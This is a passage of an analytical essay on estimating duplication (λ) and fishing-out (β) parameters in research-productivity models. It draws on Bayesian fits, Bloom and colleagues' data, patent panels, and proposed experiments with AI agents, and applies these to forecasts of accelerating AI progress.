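For most software, nobody has kept records as detailed as Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues looked at four fields where earlier studies had estimated only an average rate of improvement. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the experience they needed halved about every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. The other two fields were SAT solvers, which look for ways to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling deliveries. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the authors who had published in each field.

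A single growth rate can't determine the law's three parameters, however accurately it is measured, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, the probabilities they gave to the possible values of each parameter before looking at the data. They then updated it to a posterior, which gives more weight to the values that made the observed growth likely.

They chose very wide priors for λ and β, each with a median of 1 and 90% of its probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The two priors were independent, so the prior for r was wider still. The table shows the medians, with the 90% intervals in brackets.

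| | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1 (0.03 to 37.5) |
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

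For computer vision, the top of the interval for λ is about 21 times the bottom, compared with 3 times for the ratio r. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 25 and 8. The growth rate constrains the ratio much more tightly than either parameter, as it would on a steady trend.

The intervals for λ are still much narrower than the prior, but most of this narrowing follows from the ratio λ/β and the prior alone, not from separate information about duplication. If the data fixed the ratio at exactly R and contained no other information, these priors would give λ a median of √R and β a median of 1/√R.

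For computer vision, dividing the growth rates gives an R of 1.45. The median of λ would then be 1.20, with a 90% interval from 0.27 to 5.3. Erdil and colleagues found almost the same interval, from 0.29 to 6.0. The prior makes very large and very small values of both parameters unlikely, and when the ratio is fixed, a value of λ is plausible only if the matching value of β is too. This narrows the interval for λ without any evidence about how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

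The same reasoning explains why the median of λ is above 1 in all four fields. Both priors are centred on 1, and a ratio above 1 requires λ to be larger than β, so the update moves λ up and β down. If both priors had been centred on 0.5, the calculation for computer vision would give a median λ of 0.6 instead of 1.2, with the same ratio. Taken literally, a λ of 1.41 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.7, so that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, but this value depends on where the priors are centred.

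The prior also affects r, though less obviously. Erdil and colleagues set the typical starting rate of progress to the rate at which technology and research input would both grow along steady trends, because joint exponential growth is common in many fields. But this choice builds in the condition under which dividing the growth rates gives the right answer, and for computer vision the median r of 1.44 is almost identical to the 1.45 obtained by that division. If progress in computer vision was in fact slowing towards a lower long-run rate, as the fitted law implies for Stockfish, the true r could be well below 1.44.

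Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of starting rate has a considerable effect, and that one observation is not enough to check whether the model fits. The intervals for r depend on the law, the prior and the input measure all being reasonable, and don't account for the chance that one of them is wrong.

### Choosing the research input

Counting authors raises a further problem, because nobody knows exactly whose work contributes to a field's progress. The simple ratio of 1.45 for computer vision is based on an author count that grew about 64% a year. If progress depended on a broader group of researchers that grew half as fast, the ratio would double to 2.9.

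Erdil and colleagues note that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure of research input matters most in young fields, where the narrow measure starts from a small base and can grow much faster. For Stockfish, one could count the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The number of tests is also a narrow measure, since it leaves out what the developers learned from research elsewhere.

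*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty. AI researchers have had rapidly growing computing power, and some of their best ideas help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. Because computing power and software improved together, an estimate that attributes all the software progress to researchers may include gains they could not have made without more hardware. The estimate of r would then be too high for a future in which research labour grows quickly and hardware doesn't.

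This is the same collinearity problem with a third series. More years of the same trends wouldn't solve it, just as they wouldn't separate λ from β. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r might be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

### Later estimates

In November 2025, Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, published new estimates for three areas of AI in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes an r below 1.

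The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, almost the same as Erdil and colleagues' medians for computer vision, where the prior had a large influence. The averages are weak evidence that λ is above 1, especially because the Stockfish records, which contain far more information about λ, suggest a value of about 0.4.

Forecasters have still needed a value for each parameter, and have chosen very different ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, treats the ratio as the more reliable quantity. It divides a λ of 0.4 by an r of about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for software, to get a β of 0.32. Chan and colleagues use the averages, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how quickly AI progress might accelerate after full automation. The two models have similar values of r, about 1.25 and 1.4, but the λ that Chan and colleagues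 use is three and a half times the one in *GATE*.

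## What follows from fixing one parameter by assumption?

Most economists avoid the estimation problem by choosing a value for λ and calculating the β that fits the data. They usually choose λ = 1, although some AI forecasts use lower values, such as 0.6. The choice has a large effect on β and often a much smaller one on r.

### Setting λ to 1

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research input. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research input rose by a factor of 23, while productivity growth fell by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year on average.

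If λ is 1, the law of motion makes growth per unit of research equal to θA^(−β). With θ constant, this ratio can fall only if A rises, and each 1% rise in A lowers it by about β%. Productivity, A, rose by about 1.65% a year. Dividing the 5.1% annual fall in growth per unit of research by 1.65% gives 3.1, the β that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020.

They averaged growth rates over whole decades because yearly rates are too erratic. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this approximation shifts the American β by only a few per cent. They still advise against it because, given λ and the history of research input, the law's exact solution gives β from just three values of A.

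Bloom and colleagues justify choosing λ = 1 mainly on the grounds that their wage adjustment already accounts for differences in talent. The adjustment doesn't account for overlap, because two equally good researchers who make the same discovery both draw a full salary and count as two units of research. Erdil and colleagues, citing Ekerdt and Wu, note that it may not fully account for talent either.

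Bloom and colleagues also found no agreement among economists on a better value. If duplication is milder when research expands gradually, as they expect, λ = 1 may suit the historical record but not a sudden expansion.

They also argue that λ affects how fast research productivity falls, but not whether it falls. To check this, they repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75. In the 2017 version of the paper, this reduces the annual decline in research productivity from 5.3% to 4.1% for the United States and from 6.8% to 5.1% for computer chips. Research productivity still falls in nearly every field they studied.

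### How the choice changes β and r

The same calculation works for any λ. If s is again the percentage rate at which the growth rate itself is changing, rearranging the earlier equation for growth off the trend gives

β = (λ·g_I − s)/g_A

If research input is rising, a lower λ always gives a lower β. Duplication then explains more of the fall in growth per researcher, which leaves less for fishing out to explain.

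Unless growth is constant, the ratio r = λ/β also depends on the assumed λ. The table illustrates this with three invented technologies:

- **Steady:** research input grows by 5% a year and technology by a constant 1.5%.
- **Slowing:** the figures are the same, but the growth rate of technology falls by 0.5% of itself each year, from 1.5% to about 1.49% in the first year.
- **Accelerating:** research input grows by 20% a year and technology by 70%, and the growth rate of technology rises by 5% of itself each year, from 70% to 73.5% in the first year.

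| Assumed λ | Steady: β | Steady: r | Slowing: β | Slowing: r | Accelerating: β | Accelerating: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.30 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.21 | 0 | infinite |

For the slowing technology, the slowdown adds 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, to β regardless of λ. Halving λ therefore reduces β by less than half, so r falls, as it did in Jones's estimates. An economist who assumes λ = 1 when the true value is lower will overestimate r.

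For the accelerating technology, the bias is in the other direction. The acceleration lowers β by 5/70, or 0.07, regardless of λ, so halving λ reduces β by more than half and raises r. At λ = 0.25, β is zero, as in Romer's model, and for any lower λ it is negative.

These errors matter most when r is close to 1. In simple models of automated AI research, such as the one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose that research input grows by 50% a year and software efficiency by 60%, and that the growth rate of efficiency falls by 5% of its value each year. Then r is 1.09 if λ is 1, exactly 1 if λ is 0.5, and 0.86 if λ is 0.25. The same data would support a forecast of acceleration or of slowdown, depending on the λ that the forecaster assumed.

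### A recalculation with λ = 0.75

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use the American estimates to forecast how much AI could speed up technological progress in general. They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, and attribute the lower β to Bloom and colleagues. The formula also gives this value. Research input grew by 4.3% a year and the growth rate of productivity fell by about 0.8% a year in relative terms, so β is (0.75 × 4.3 + 0.8)/1.65, or about 2.4.

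| Assumed λ | β for the American economy | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 barely changes r, because American growth was nearly steady. Across the whole table, β falls by almost two-thirds and r by about a third.

The value of 0.75 for λ is an assumption. Bloom and colleagues chose it as an example to test whether their results were robust. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopted it because, they say, λ is hard to separate from β in economy-wide data. They describe it as conservative and cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

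λ has a much larger effect on their forecast than on r. They ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade, which means making technology grow ten times as fast as before. In their approximate calculation, research effort first jumps by a factor of 10^(1/λ), which is about 21.5 when λ is 0.75, to raise the growth rate tenfold at once. It then grows by 40% a year, ten times its old rate of 4%, to keep technology growing at the new pace. By the end of the decade, research effort is about 620 times what it was at the start.

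The same calculation gives a factor of about 290 with λ = 1 and about 2,900 with λ = 0.5. In their conservative scenario for AI, research effort rises about ten-million-fold in a decade, so an error of this size in λ wouldn't overturn their conclusion, though it could overturn a forecast with a much smaller rise.

### Adding up all past research

Some estimates of r assume λ = 1 without stating it. An analyst adds up all past research in a field, then counts how many times the technology doubled for each doubling of that total. In regression form, the estimate of r is the slope of ln A on the logarithm of cumulative research input.

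In the exact solution of the law of motion, however, progress depends on the accumulated value of I^λ, which equals accumulated research input only if λ is 1. In that case, a hundred researchers working for one year achieve as much as one researcher working for a hundred years. If λ is 0.5, the hundred researchers achieve only a tenth as much as the lone researcher, because the square root of 100 is 10.

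Once A is far above its starting level, the solution is approximately

ln A = constant + (1/β) × ln(accumulated I^λ)

If λ is 1, the slope 1/β equals r. If λ is below 1, the error from using ordinary cumulative input depends on how research input has grown.

If research input grows at a steady exponential rate, the assumption causes no error in the long run. Accumulated I eventually grows at g_I and accumulated I^λ at λ·g_I, so the regression slope is λ/β, which is the true r. But if research input is constant, both totals grow in proportion to time and the slope is 1/β. With λ = 0.5, that is twice the true r.

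Suppose a new field has 100 researchers for ten years and 400 for the next ten, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r is 0.5. In the second decade, cumulative research grows fivefold, from 1,000 researcher-years to 5,000. Technology only triples, because the accumulated square root of research input rises from 100 to 300. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 therefore estimates r as ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68.

An analyst who knew λ could avoid this error by raising each year's research input to the power λ before adding the inputs up, then multiplying the slope by λ. If she didn't know λ, she could repeat the calculation for several values of λ to see how much her estimate of r depends on it.

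### Which conclusions hold for any λ?

If research input is rising and growth is constant or falling, β is positive for every λ above zero, because λ·g_I is positive and subtracting s, which is zero or negative, can't reduce it. Bloom and colleagues' central claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve therefore doesn't depend on setting λ to 1. The claim still requires research to have some effect on progress, which the American data alone can't establish.

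If growth is rising, the sign of β depends on whether λ is above or below s/g_I. Similarly, when Bloom and colleagues measured cancer research input by publications and results by reductions in mortality, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year with λ = 1 but rose by 0.4% a year with λ = 0.75. These figures imply that research input grew by about 4% a year and yearly results by about 3.4%, so productivity growth changes sign at a λ of about 0.85.

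Trying different values of λ doesn't test the assumption that θ is constant. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that new ideas may have become harder to sell instead of harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted their research towards protecting their market position. Either change could lower θ, and the estimate of fishing out would then wrongly include the fall in θ.

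To explain the whole American decline without any fishing out, θ would have had to fall by 5.1% a year if λ is 1, but only by about 1.9% a year if λ is 0.25. The more duplication an economist assumes, the more easily explanations like these can replace fishing out.

The size of β clearly depends on λ, and so do many comparisons between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for several crops, using yield per acre as the measure of technology. In one of their two ways of counting research, soybeans and wheat have almost the same β when λ is 1. Their results for λ = 1 and λ = 0.75 also imply the growth of research input for each crop, which gives approximate values of β for other λ:

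| Assumed λ | β for soybeans | β for wheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Soybean research grew by nearly 5% a year and wheat research by less than 2%, so with a lower λ, duplication accounts for much more of the soybean decline. At λ = 0.5, fishing out appears considerably stronger in wheat than in soybeans. The two crops might also have different values of λ, in which case no single row of the table would give the right comparison.

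A large difference between fields can survive this uncertainty. In the 2017 version of the paper, β is 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy when λ = 1. Even if λ were 1 for chips and 0.1 for the economy, the same figures would give the economy a β of about 0.6. Measuring chips by the number of transistors along an edge instead of on the whole surface would double their β to 0.4, which is still lower than the economy's.

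For chips, r doesn't depend on λ, because Bloom and colleagues take the number of transistors to grow at a constant 35% a year. Research input grows by 6.8% a year, so r is about 5. The choice of which companies' research to count has a larger effect. Across their industry-wide measures, research input grew by between 4.8% and 7.6% a year, so r ranges from 4.6 to 7.3.

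## Can data on firms and countries supply the missing parameter?

A single economy has only one history, in which research and knowledge usually rise together. Data on firms and countries cover many histories, and some firms and countries expand their research much faster than others. The main estimates based on these differences, or on patent records, suggest that 1% more research produces 0.2% to 0.5% more new ideas. These estimates may not equal λ, because comparisons between firms or countries show what happens when one expands its research and its rivals don't.

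### How a panel helps

A panel is a dataset that follows many units, such as firms or countries, over the same years. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 researchers and make 100 discoveries a year, and both can use everything the world already knows. Ten years later, the first country still has 1,000 researchers but makes 80 discoveries a year, while the second has 2,000 researchers and makes 113.

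The first country's fall to 80 discoveries shows how much harder research became for everyone. The second country would presumably also have fallen to 80 without its extra researchers. With twice as many researchers, it makes 1.41 times that many discoveries. Since 1.41 is about 2^0.5, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research is 0.5.

With many countries, an economist does the same thing by regression:

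ln N = country effect + year effect + e × ln I

Here N is a country's number of new ideas in a year, I is its research input and e is the elasticity. The country effect is a constant for each country that allows for permanent differences between countries. The year effect is a constant for each year that all the countries share. In the law of motion, the number of new ideas is θ I^λ A^φ. If every country uses the same stock of ideas, A, the year effect absorbs the term θA^φ, so the economist doesn't need to measure A.

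This works even if research grows along a steady trend in every country, as long as the trends differ. If e equaled λ, she could then calculate β from the growth rates of research and technology. American productivity growth was slowing slightly, so β for the United States isn't exactly proportional to λ. An e of 0.5 would give a β of (0.5 × 4.3 + 0.8)/1.65, or about 1.8.

The method depends on the countries sharing a stock of ideas. If each country learned only from its own discoveries and was on its own steady trend, its technology would grow at r times the growth rate of its research. Data on any number of such countries would identify r, but not λ or β.

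### Estimates from patents

Most studies of this kind count patents. *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity* (Abdih and Joutz, 2006) compares its results with those of Porter and Stern (2000), who followed sixteen rich countries from 1973 to 1993. Porter and Stern measured each country's new ideas by the American patents its companies and institutions received three years later, its research input by its number of scientists and engineers, and its stock of ideas by the sum of its earlier patents.

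Their results depend heavily on how they allowed for the passage of time and for knowledge from abroad. The table shows the percentage change in new patents that goes with a 1% rise in each quantity.

| What the regression allows for | Researchers | Country's own patent stock | Other countries' patent stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country effects and year effects | 0.48 | 1.19 | not included |
| Country effects only | 0.85 | 0.02 | not included |
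| Country effects and foreign patents | 0.81 | 1.03 | −1.05 |
| Time trend, income in 1967 and foreign patents | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.01 |

The standard error for researchers in the first row is 0.06, far smaller than the differences between the rows, so the choice of regression matters much more than statistical noise.

Abdih and Joutz estimated both exponents from a single American time series covering 1953 to 1997. They could do this because they measured new ideas by domestic patent applications and the stock of ideas by accumulated American and foreign applications. They found that the elasticity of new ideas was 0.21 with respect to researchers and 1.44 with respect to the stock. They also found an unexplained downward trend in patenting of 2.3% a year.

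The downward trend makes the other two numbers less certain. The number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year, so raising λ by 0.1 and making the downward trend steeper by 0.43 percentage points a year would leave average patent growth unchanged. Only departures from steady growth can distinguish the two possibilities, and the largest departure was a surge in patenting after 1985. Abdih and Joutz give the later years a separate constant and cite evidence that the surge reflected real innovation. They also cite Jaffe and Lerner, who argue instead that changes in the courts and the patent office made it easier to patent unoriginal ideas.

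Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average elasticity of about 0.2 for research input, so doubling research would raise the number of new ideas by only about 15%. Their earlier analysis, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found that the average exponent on the stock of ideas, φ, was slightly below 1.

A φ close to 1 means a β close to 0, far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the United States with λ = 1. The two values of β are not directly comparable, because the first is for technology measured by patents and the second for technology measured by productivity. In Abdih and Joutz's estimates, 1% more patents go with only about 0.1% more productivity. If productivity is proportional to patents raised to the power 0.1, β is ten times as large for productivity as for patents, and λ is the same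 for both. A φ of 0.9 for patents then corresponds to a β of 1 for productivity, and a φ of 0.8 to a β of 2.

The low estimates of λ also reduce the disagreement. If λ is 0.25, the same calculation from the American growth rates gives a β for productivity of (0.25 × 4.3 + 0.8)/1.65, or about 1.1, which matches a φ of 0.89 for patents. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the link between patents and productivity is so weak in Abdih and Joutz's data that they couldn't rule out a link of zero. φ is a poor guide to fishing out when it is close to 1, because an error of 0.1 in φ, which is small by the standards of this literature, changes β for productivity by 1.

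### Why the estimates differ

According to Sequeira and Neves, estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher when studies measure research by the number of workers. One likely reason is that part of any increase in spending goes to higher salaries instead of more research. Erdil and colleagues warn about this effect where research budgets are already large.

Estimates are also higher in studies that use instruments for research input, possibly because research is measured with error. Country fixed effects remove the large, lasting differences between countries and leave mostly small changes from year to year. If half of the remaining variation in measured research is error, the estimate from an ordinary regression will be only about half the true elasticity. A good instrument is unrelated to those errors, so it removes this bias.

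Samples that include only rich countries also give lower elasticities, and studies that allow for links between countries give higher ones. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that the published estimates are not a fair sample of all those economists have made. The average of 0.2 therefore combines studies that measured different things and isn't necessarily close to the true value for any particular field.

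The patent stock creates a further problem because it is made up of past patents. If a country's firms start to patent minor improvements that they used to keep secret, new patents rise first and the stock rises after them. In a regression, this can look like old ideas helping researchers find new ones, which would push the estimate of φ towards or above 1. Country effects don't correct for this because they remove only permanent differences in patenting habits.

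### Races between rivals

Even with perfect measurements, a panel can miss most of the duplication in a field. Suppose ten laboratories race for the same discoveries, and each wins a share equal to its share of the researchers. Together they have 1,000 researchers and make 100 discoveries a year, and the field's true λ is 0.5.

| Researchers | Discoveries by laboratory A | Discoveries by each other laboratory | Total |
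|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in every laboratory | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 200 in A, 100 in each of the others | 19.1 | 9.5 | 105 |
| 200 in every laboratory | 14.1 | 14.1 | 141 |

When only laboratory A doubles its staff, it makes exactly twice as many discoveries as each of its rivals. A panel regression therefore gives an elasticity of 1, as if there were no duplication. But the other laboratories would have made most of A's extra discoveries. Their losses, from 10 discoveries each to 9.5, appear in the regression as a slightly worse year for everyone.

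The algebra gives the same result for any λ. If I is the field's total research input and I_A is laboratory A's, then A's discoveries are

N_A = (I_A / I) × θ I^λ A^φ

where the A in A^φ is the stock of ideas, as before. Taking logarithms gives

ln N_A = ln I_A + [ln θ + φ ln A + (λ − 1) ln I]

Everything in the square brackets, including λ, is the same for all ten laboratories, so the year effect absorbs it. The coefficient on ln I_A is 1 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.9.

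Real laboratories also duplicate work internally, which would bring the panel elasticity below 1. A panel can detect this internal duplication. For the whole field, λ is the panel elasticity plus the percentage change in each laboratory's output when its rivals' research rises by 1%. In the race, the rivals' effect is −0.5, so λ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If laboratories mainly helped one another, for example by sharing results quickly, the rivals' effect would be positive and λ would be higher than the panel elasticity.

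Porter and Stern's own model includes a race of this kind. In it, the world's new patents equal the countries' combined ideas raised to a power ρ, and each country receives patents in proportion to the ideas it contributed. If every country had 1% more researchers, the world would gain λρ% more patents. The year effects remove ρ, so the estimate of 0.48 is for λ alone. If ρ were 0.5, the elasticity for the whole world would be 0.24, but the regression results would be the same.

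The estimate of fishing out also depends on whether it is for one country or the world. In the third row of the table of Porter and Stern's results, the elasticity is 1.03 for a country's own patent stock and −1.05 for the foreign stock. If every stock grew by 1%, the two effects would almost cancel, which implies a φ of about 0 and a β of about 1 for the world. Old ideas seem to help the country that had them but make it harder for other countries to find something new enough to patent. A researcher who looked only at the domestic stock would conclude that patent growth hardly gets harder.

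The foreign figure is less reliable than the domestic one, because the world's patent stock rises fairly smoothly over time, as do many other things that could affect patenting. Porter and Stern could estimate the foreign figure only by replacing the year effects with a simple trend or leaving them out. Klüppel and Knott's finding that American firms with more knowledge produce more new knowledge also calls for caution, because a firm's own knowledge can help it even while the whole field runs out of easy discoveries.

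### Less able recruits

Rivalry between laboratories can hide duplication, and other forces can be mistaken for it. One such force is a fall in the average ability of researchers as research expands. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate this fall for the United States in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*.

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from earnings. Among American graduates, people who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu combine this evidence with changes in pay and employment since 1960 in a model where people choose whether to go to college and whether to become researchers. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

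Over roughly the same period, the share of American workers in research tripled. Three times as many researchers, whose average ability is 51% of the earlier level, supply only 1.53 times as much effective research. An economist who counted researchers without adjusting for ability would see output rise as if λ were 0.39, because 3^0.39 is about 1.53, even if no two researchers duplicated each other's work.

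Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment removes only part of this effect, because the expansion of college education, to which Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline, also lowered the ability of the typical graduate. If the wage used for the correction reflects this lower ability, dividing by it makes research input appear to grow faster than it did.

Ekerdt and Wu measure research in units of ability and set λ to 1, so they correct for falling ability but don't estimate duplication. If effective research grew more slowly, the same technological progress implies a higher r. For example, a 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, effective research grew by only 1.4% a year, and r would be 1.85 times as high as an estimate based on head count. Ekerdt and Wu's full calculation also raises predicted long-run growth by a factor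 of 1.85, or by half a percentage point a year in Jones's model.

The estimated size of the fall depends on how well earnings measure research ability and on the distribution of ability assumed for the decades before detailed records began. The direction is easier to defend because the evidence from people changing jobs doesn't rely on that assumption.

The average ability of researchers falls in their model because research takes a growing share of the workforce. If the whole population doubled and the share stayed the same, average ability wouldn't change. A λ estimated from the expansion since 1960 would therefore be too low for a forecast in which research grows only with the population. It would also be too low for identical copies of a computer program, which are all equally able.

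### Missing equipment

Researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. If the number of researchers doubles but their equipment doesn't, some will have to wait for a microscope, and output will less than double for a reason unrelated to duplication.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate how easily equipment and researchers can replace each other, using American data from 1968 to 2019 and patent applications as the measure of output. They find an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, so when equipment becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories use about 0.7% to 0.8% more equipment per researcher. A value below 1 means that each input is hard to replace with the other.

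For an elasticity of 0.75, the standard formula for total research input is

input = [s K^(−1/3) + (1 − s) R^(−1/3)]^(−3)

where K is equipment, R is the number of researchers, both start at 1, and s is equipment's initial share of research costs. Doubling both inputs doubles the total. The table shows what happens if only the number of researchers doubles and there is no duplication.

| Equipment's initial share of costs | Rise in total input | λ that the rise would suggest |
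|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 72% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.47 |

At a share of 50%, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise the total only eightfold. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, calculate from American research budgets that equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of costs in most scientific and engineering fields. At those shares, a shortage of equipment could explain a measured λ somewhat below 1, but not one of 0.2.

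Over long periods, leaving out equipment can bias λ in the opposite direction. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labour by 2.1%. When equipment and staff expand together, a regression that includes only staff attributes the equipment's effect to staff. Porter and Stern's results show signs of this. When they measured knowledge by productivity instead of patents, the elasticity for researchers was 0.94, and it fell to 0.67 once they included each country's total capital stock.

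Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find and that a scarcity of research capital has held back discovery instead. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they measure output by the number of new patents, not the percentage growth of the patent stock. Constant output from given inputs therefore corresponds to a φ of 0 and a β of 1. They acknowledge that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain.

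Another concern is that their capital series may partly measure past research effort instead of equipment. They build it by adding up investment in research and development and writing off 15% a year, and American national accounts include researchers' salaries in that investment.

### Sudden changes in funding and staffing

Studying a sudden, externally caused change in a research input avoids the problem that successful research attracts money and staff. The effect measured depends on which input changed and who is in the comparison group.

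In 2002, a policy change in Denmark increased the number of PhD places. Ekerdt and Wu cite work by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially as enrolment grew. This is direct evidence that a rapid expansion can recruit less able people, but it doesn't measure how often the additional researchers duplicated other people's work.

The opening of the Diamond Light Source, a British facility that produces intense X-rays for experiments, changed the supply of equipment instead. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Helmers and Overman, who found that scientists near the facility then published more than scientists elsewhere in Britain. The result shows that research capital matters, at least for people with access to it. But the local gain would be larger than the national one if some of the extra papers reported discoveries that scientists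 elsewhere would otherwise have made, as in the race between ten laboratories.

Measuring λ for a whole field requires comparing groups large enough to contain the rivals. Suppose a government picked ten of twenty similar scientific fields by lottery and doubled the number of researchers in each, with equally able recruits and enough equipment for everyone. Competing laboratories would be in the same field, so their duplication would reduce that field's total instead of being absorbed by a year effect. In the first years, before the stocks of ideas diverged much, the chosen fields would make discoveries twice as fast as the others if λ were 1, 41% faster if it were 0.5, and 15% faster if it were 0.2.

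## Can experiments with AI agents measure each parameter?

An experimenter can choose how many AI agents work on a technology and how advanced it is when they start, so she can vary research effort and technology separately instead of waiting for them to move separately on their own. Several groups have published experiments that vary the number of agents, which helps to measure λ, but β has proved harder to measure.

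### A two-way experiment

Suppose the technology is a computer program, and A is its speed. The experimenter takes three versions from the program's history: an early one, one that is twice as fast and one that is four times as fast. She gives each version to 1, 4 and 16 agents for a day, using fresh agents every time, and measures how much faster they make it. These results are hypothetical:

| Starting version | 1 agent | 4 agents | 16 agents |
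|---|---|---|---|
| Early | **2%** | 4% | 8% |
| Twice as fast | 1% | **2%** | 4% |
| Four times as fast | 0.5% | 1% | **2%** |

In every row, four times as many agents make twice as much progress, so 4^λ is 2 and λ is 0.5. In every column, progress halves when the starting version is twice as fast, so β is 1.

The bold figures show what the historical record would contain if research effort had quadrupled each time the program's speed doubled. Growth would always have been 2%, which also fits a λ of 1 and a β of 2. But with those values, four agents working on the early version would have made 8% progress instead of 4%. The cells that distinguish the two pairs of values are missing from the historical record, but the experiment measures them.

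The experimenter sets the number of agents, so a lucky discovery can't attract more researchers and distort the estimate of λ. She can also keep θ constant by using the same AI model, instructions and equipment throughout.

The gains in this grid are small. If they were large, a bigger team would get further and face harder problems before the day ended, and its total progress would make λ look too low. A better method is then to measure how long each team takes to reach the same target. For a constant number of agents N working for a time T, the exact solution of the law of motion is

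A_end^β − A_start^β = β·θ·N^λ·T

The left-hand side is the same for every team that starts from the same version and reaches the target, so N^λ·T must be the same too. If four agents take half as long as one, λ is 0.5, whatever the value of β. This works for any score that rises with A, because changing the units doesn't change when a team reaches the target.

The experimenter must also decide whether to add compute along with the agents. If each added agent comes with its own compute, she measures λ for research input as a whole. If all the agents share a fixed supply, she measures the labour exponent, which is the percentage rise in the pace of progress from 1% more research labour with compute held fixed. The labour exponent is normally lower than λ because the agents compete for computing time.

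### Trammell's proposals

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests an experiment like one row of the grid. He would give increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. He would also test how much larger the group can get before this happens if the agents have better coordination tools. His wider theory is that only so much research can usefully happen at once. If so, λ would fall as the number of agents grows.

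His example of a suitable problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

The old records could also serve as the rows of the grid. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents already start from each successive record, but their task is to reproduce the next known improvement, not discover a new one. Measuring β is complicated by the fact that a version that trains 31 times as fast lets an agent run up to 31 times as many experiments in a day. The extra experiments would partly hide the growing scarcity of ideas, unless the experimenter gave every team the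 same number of training runs instead of the same amount of time.

In the paper that accompanies his article, Trammell also proposes testing whether people could have found past improvements simultaneously. Suppose one record cut training time by 5%, and a later one cut it by another 5%. An experimenter could apply the later change to code that lacks the earlier one. If it still saves 5%, two teams could have found the changes at the same time. If it saves nothing, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

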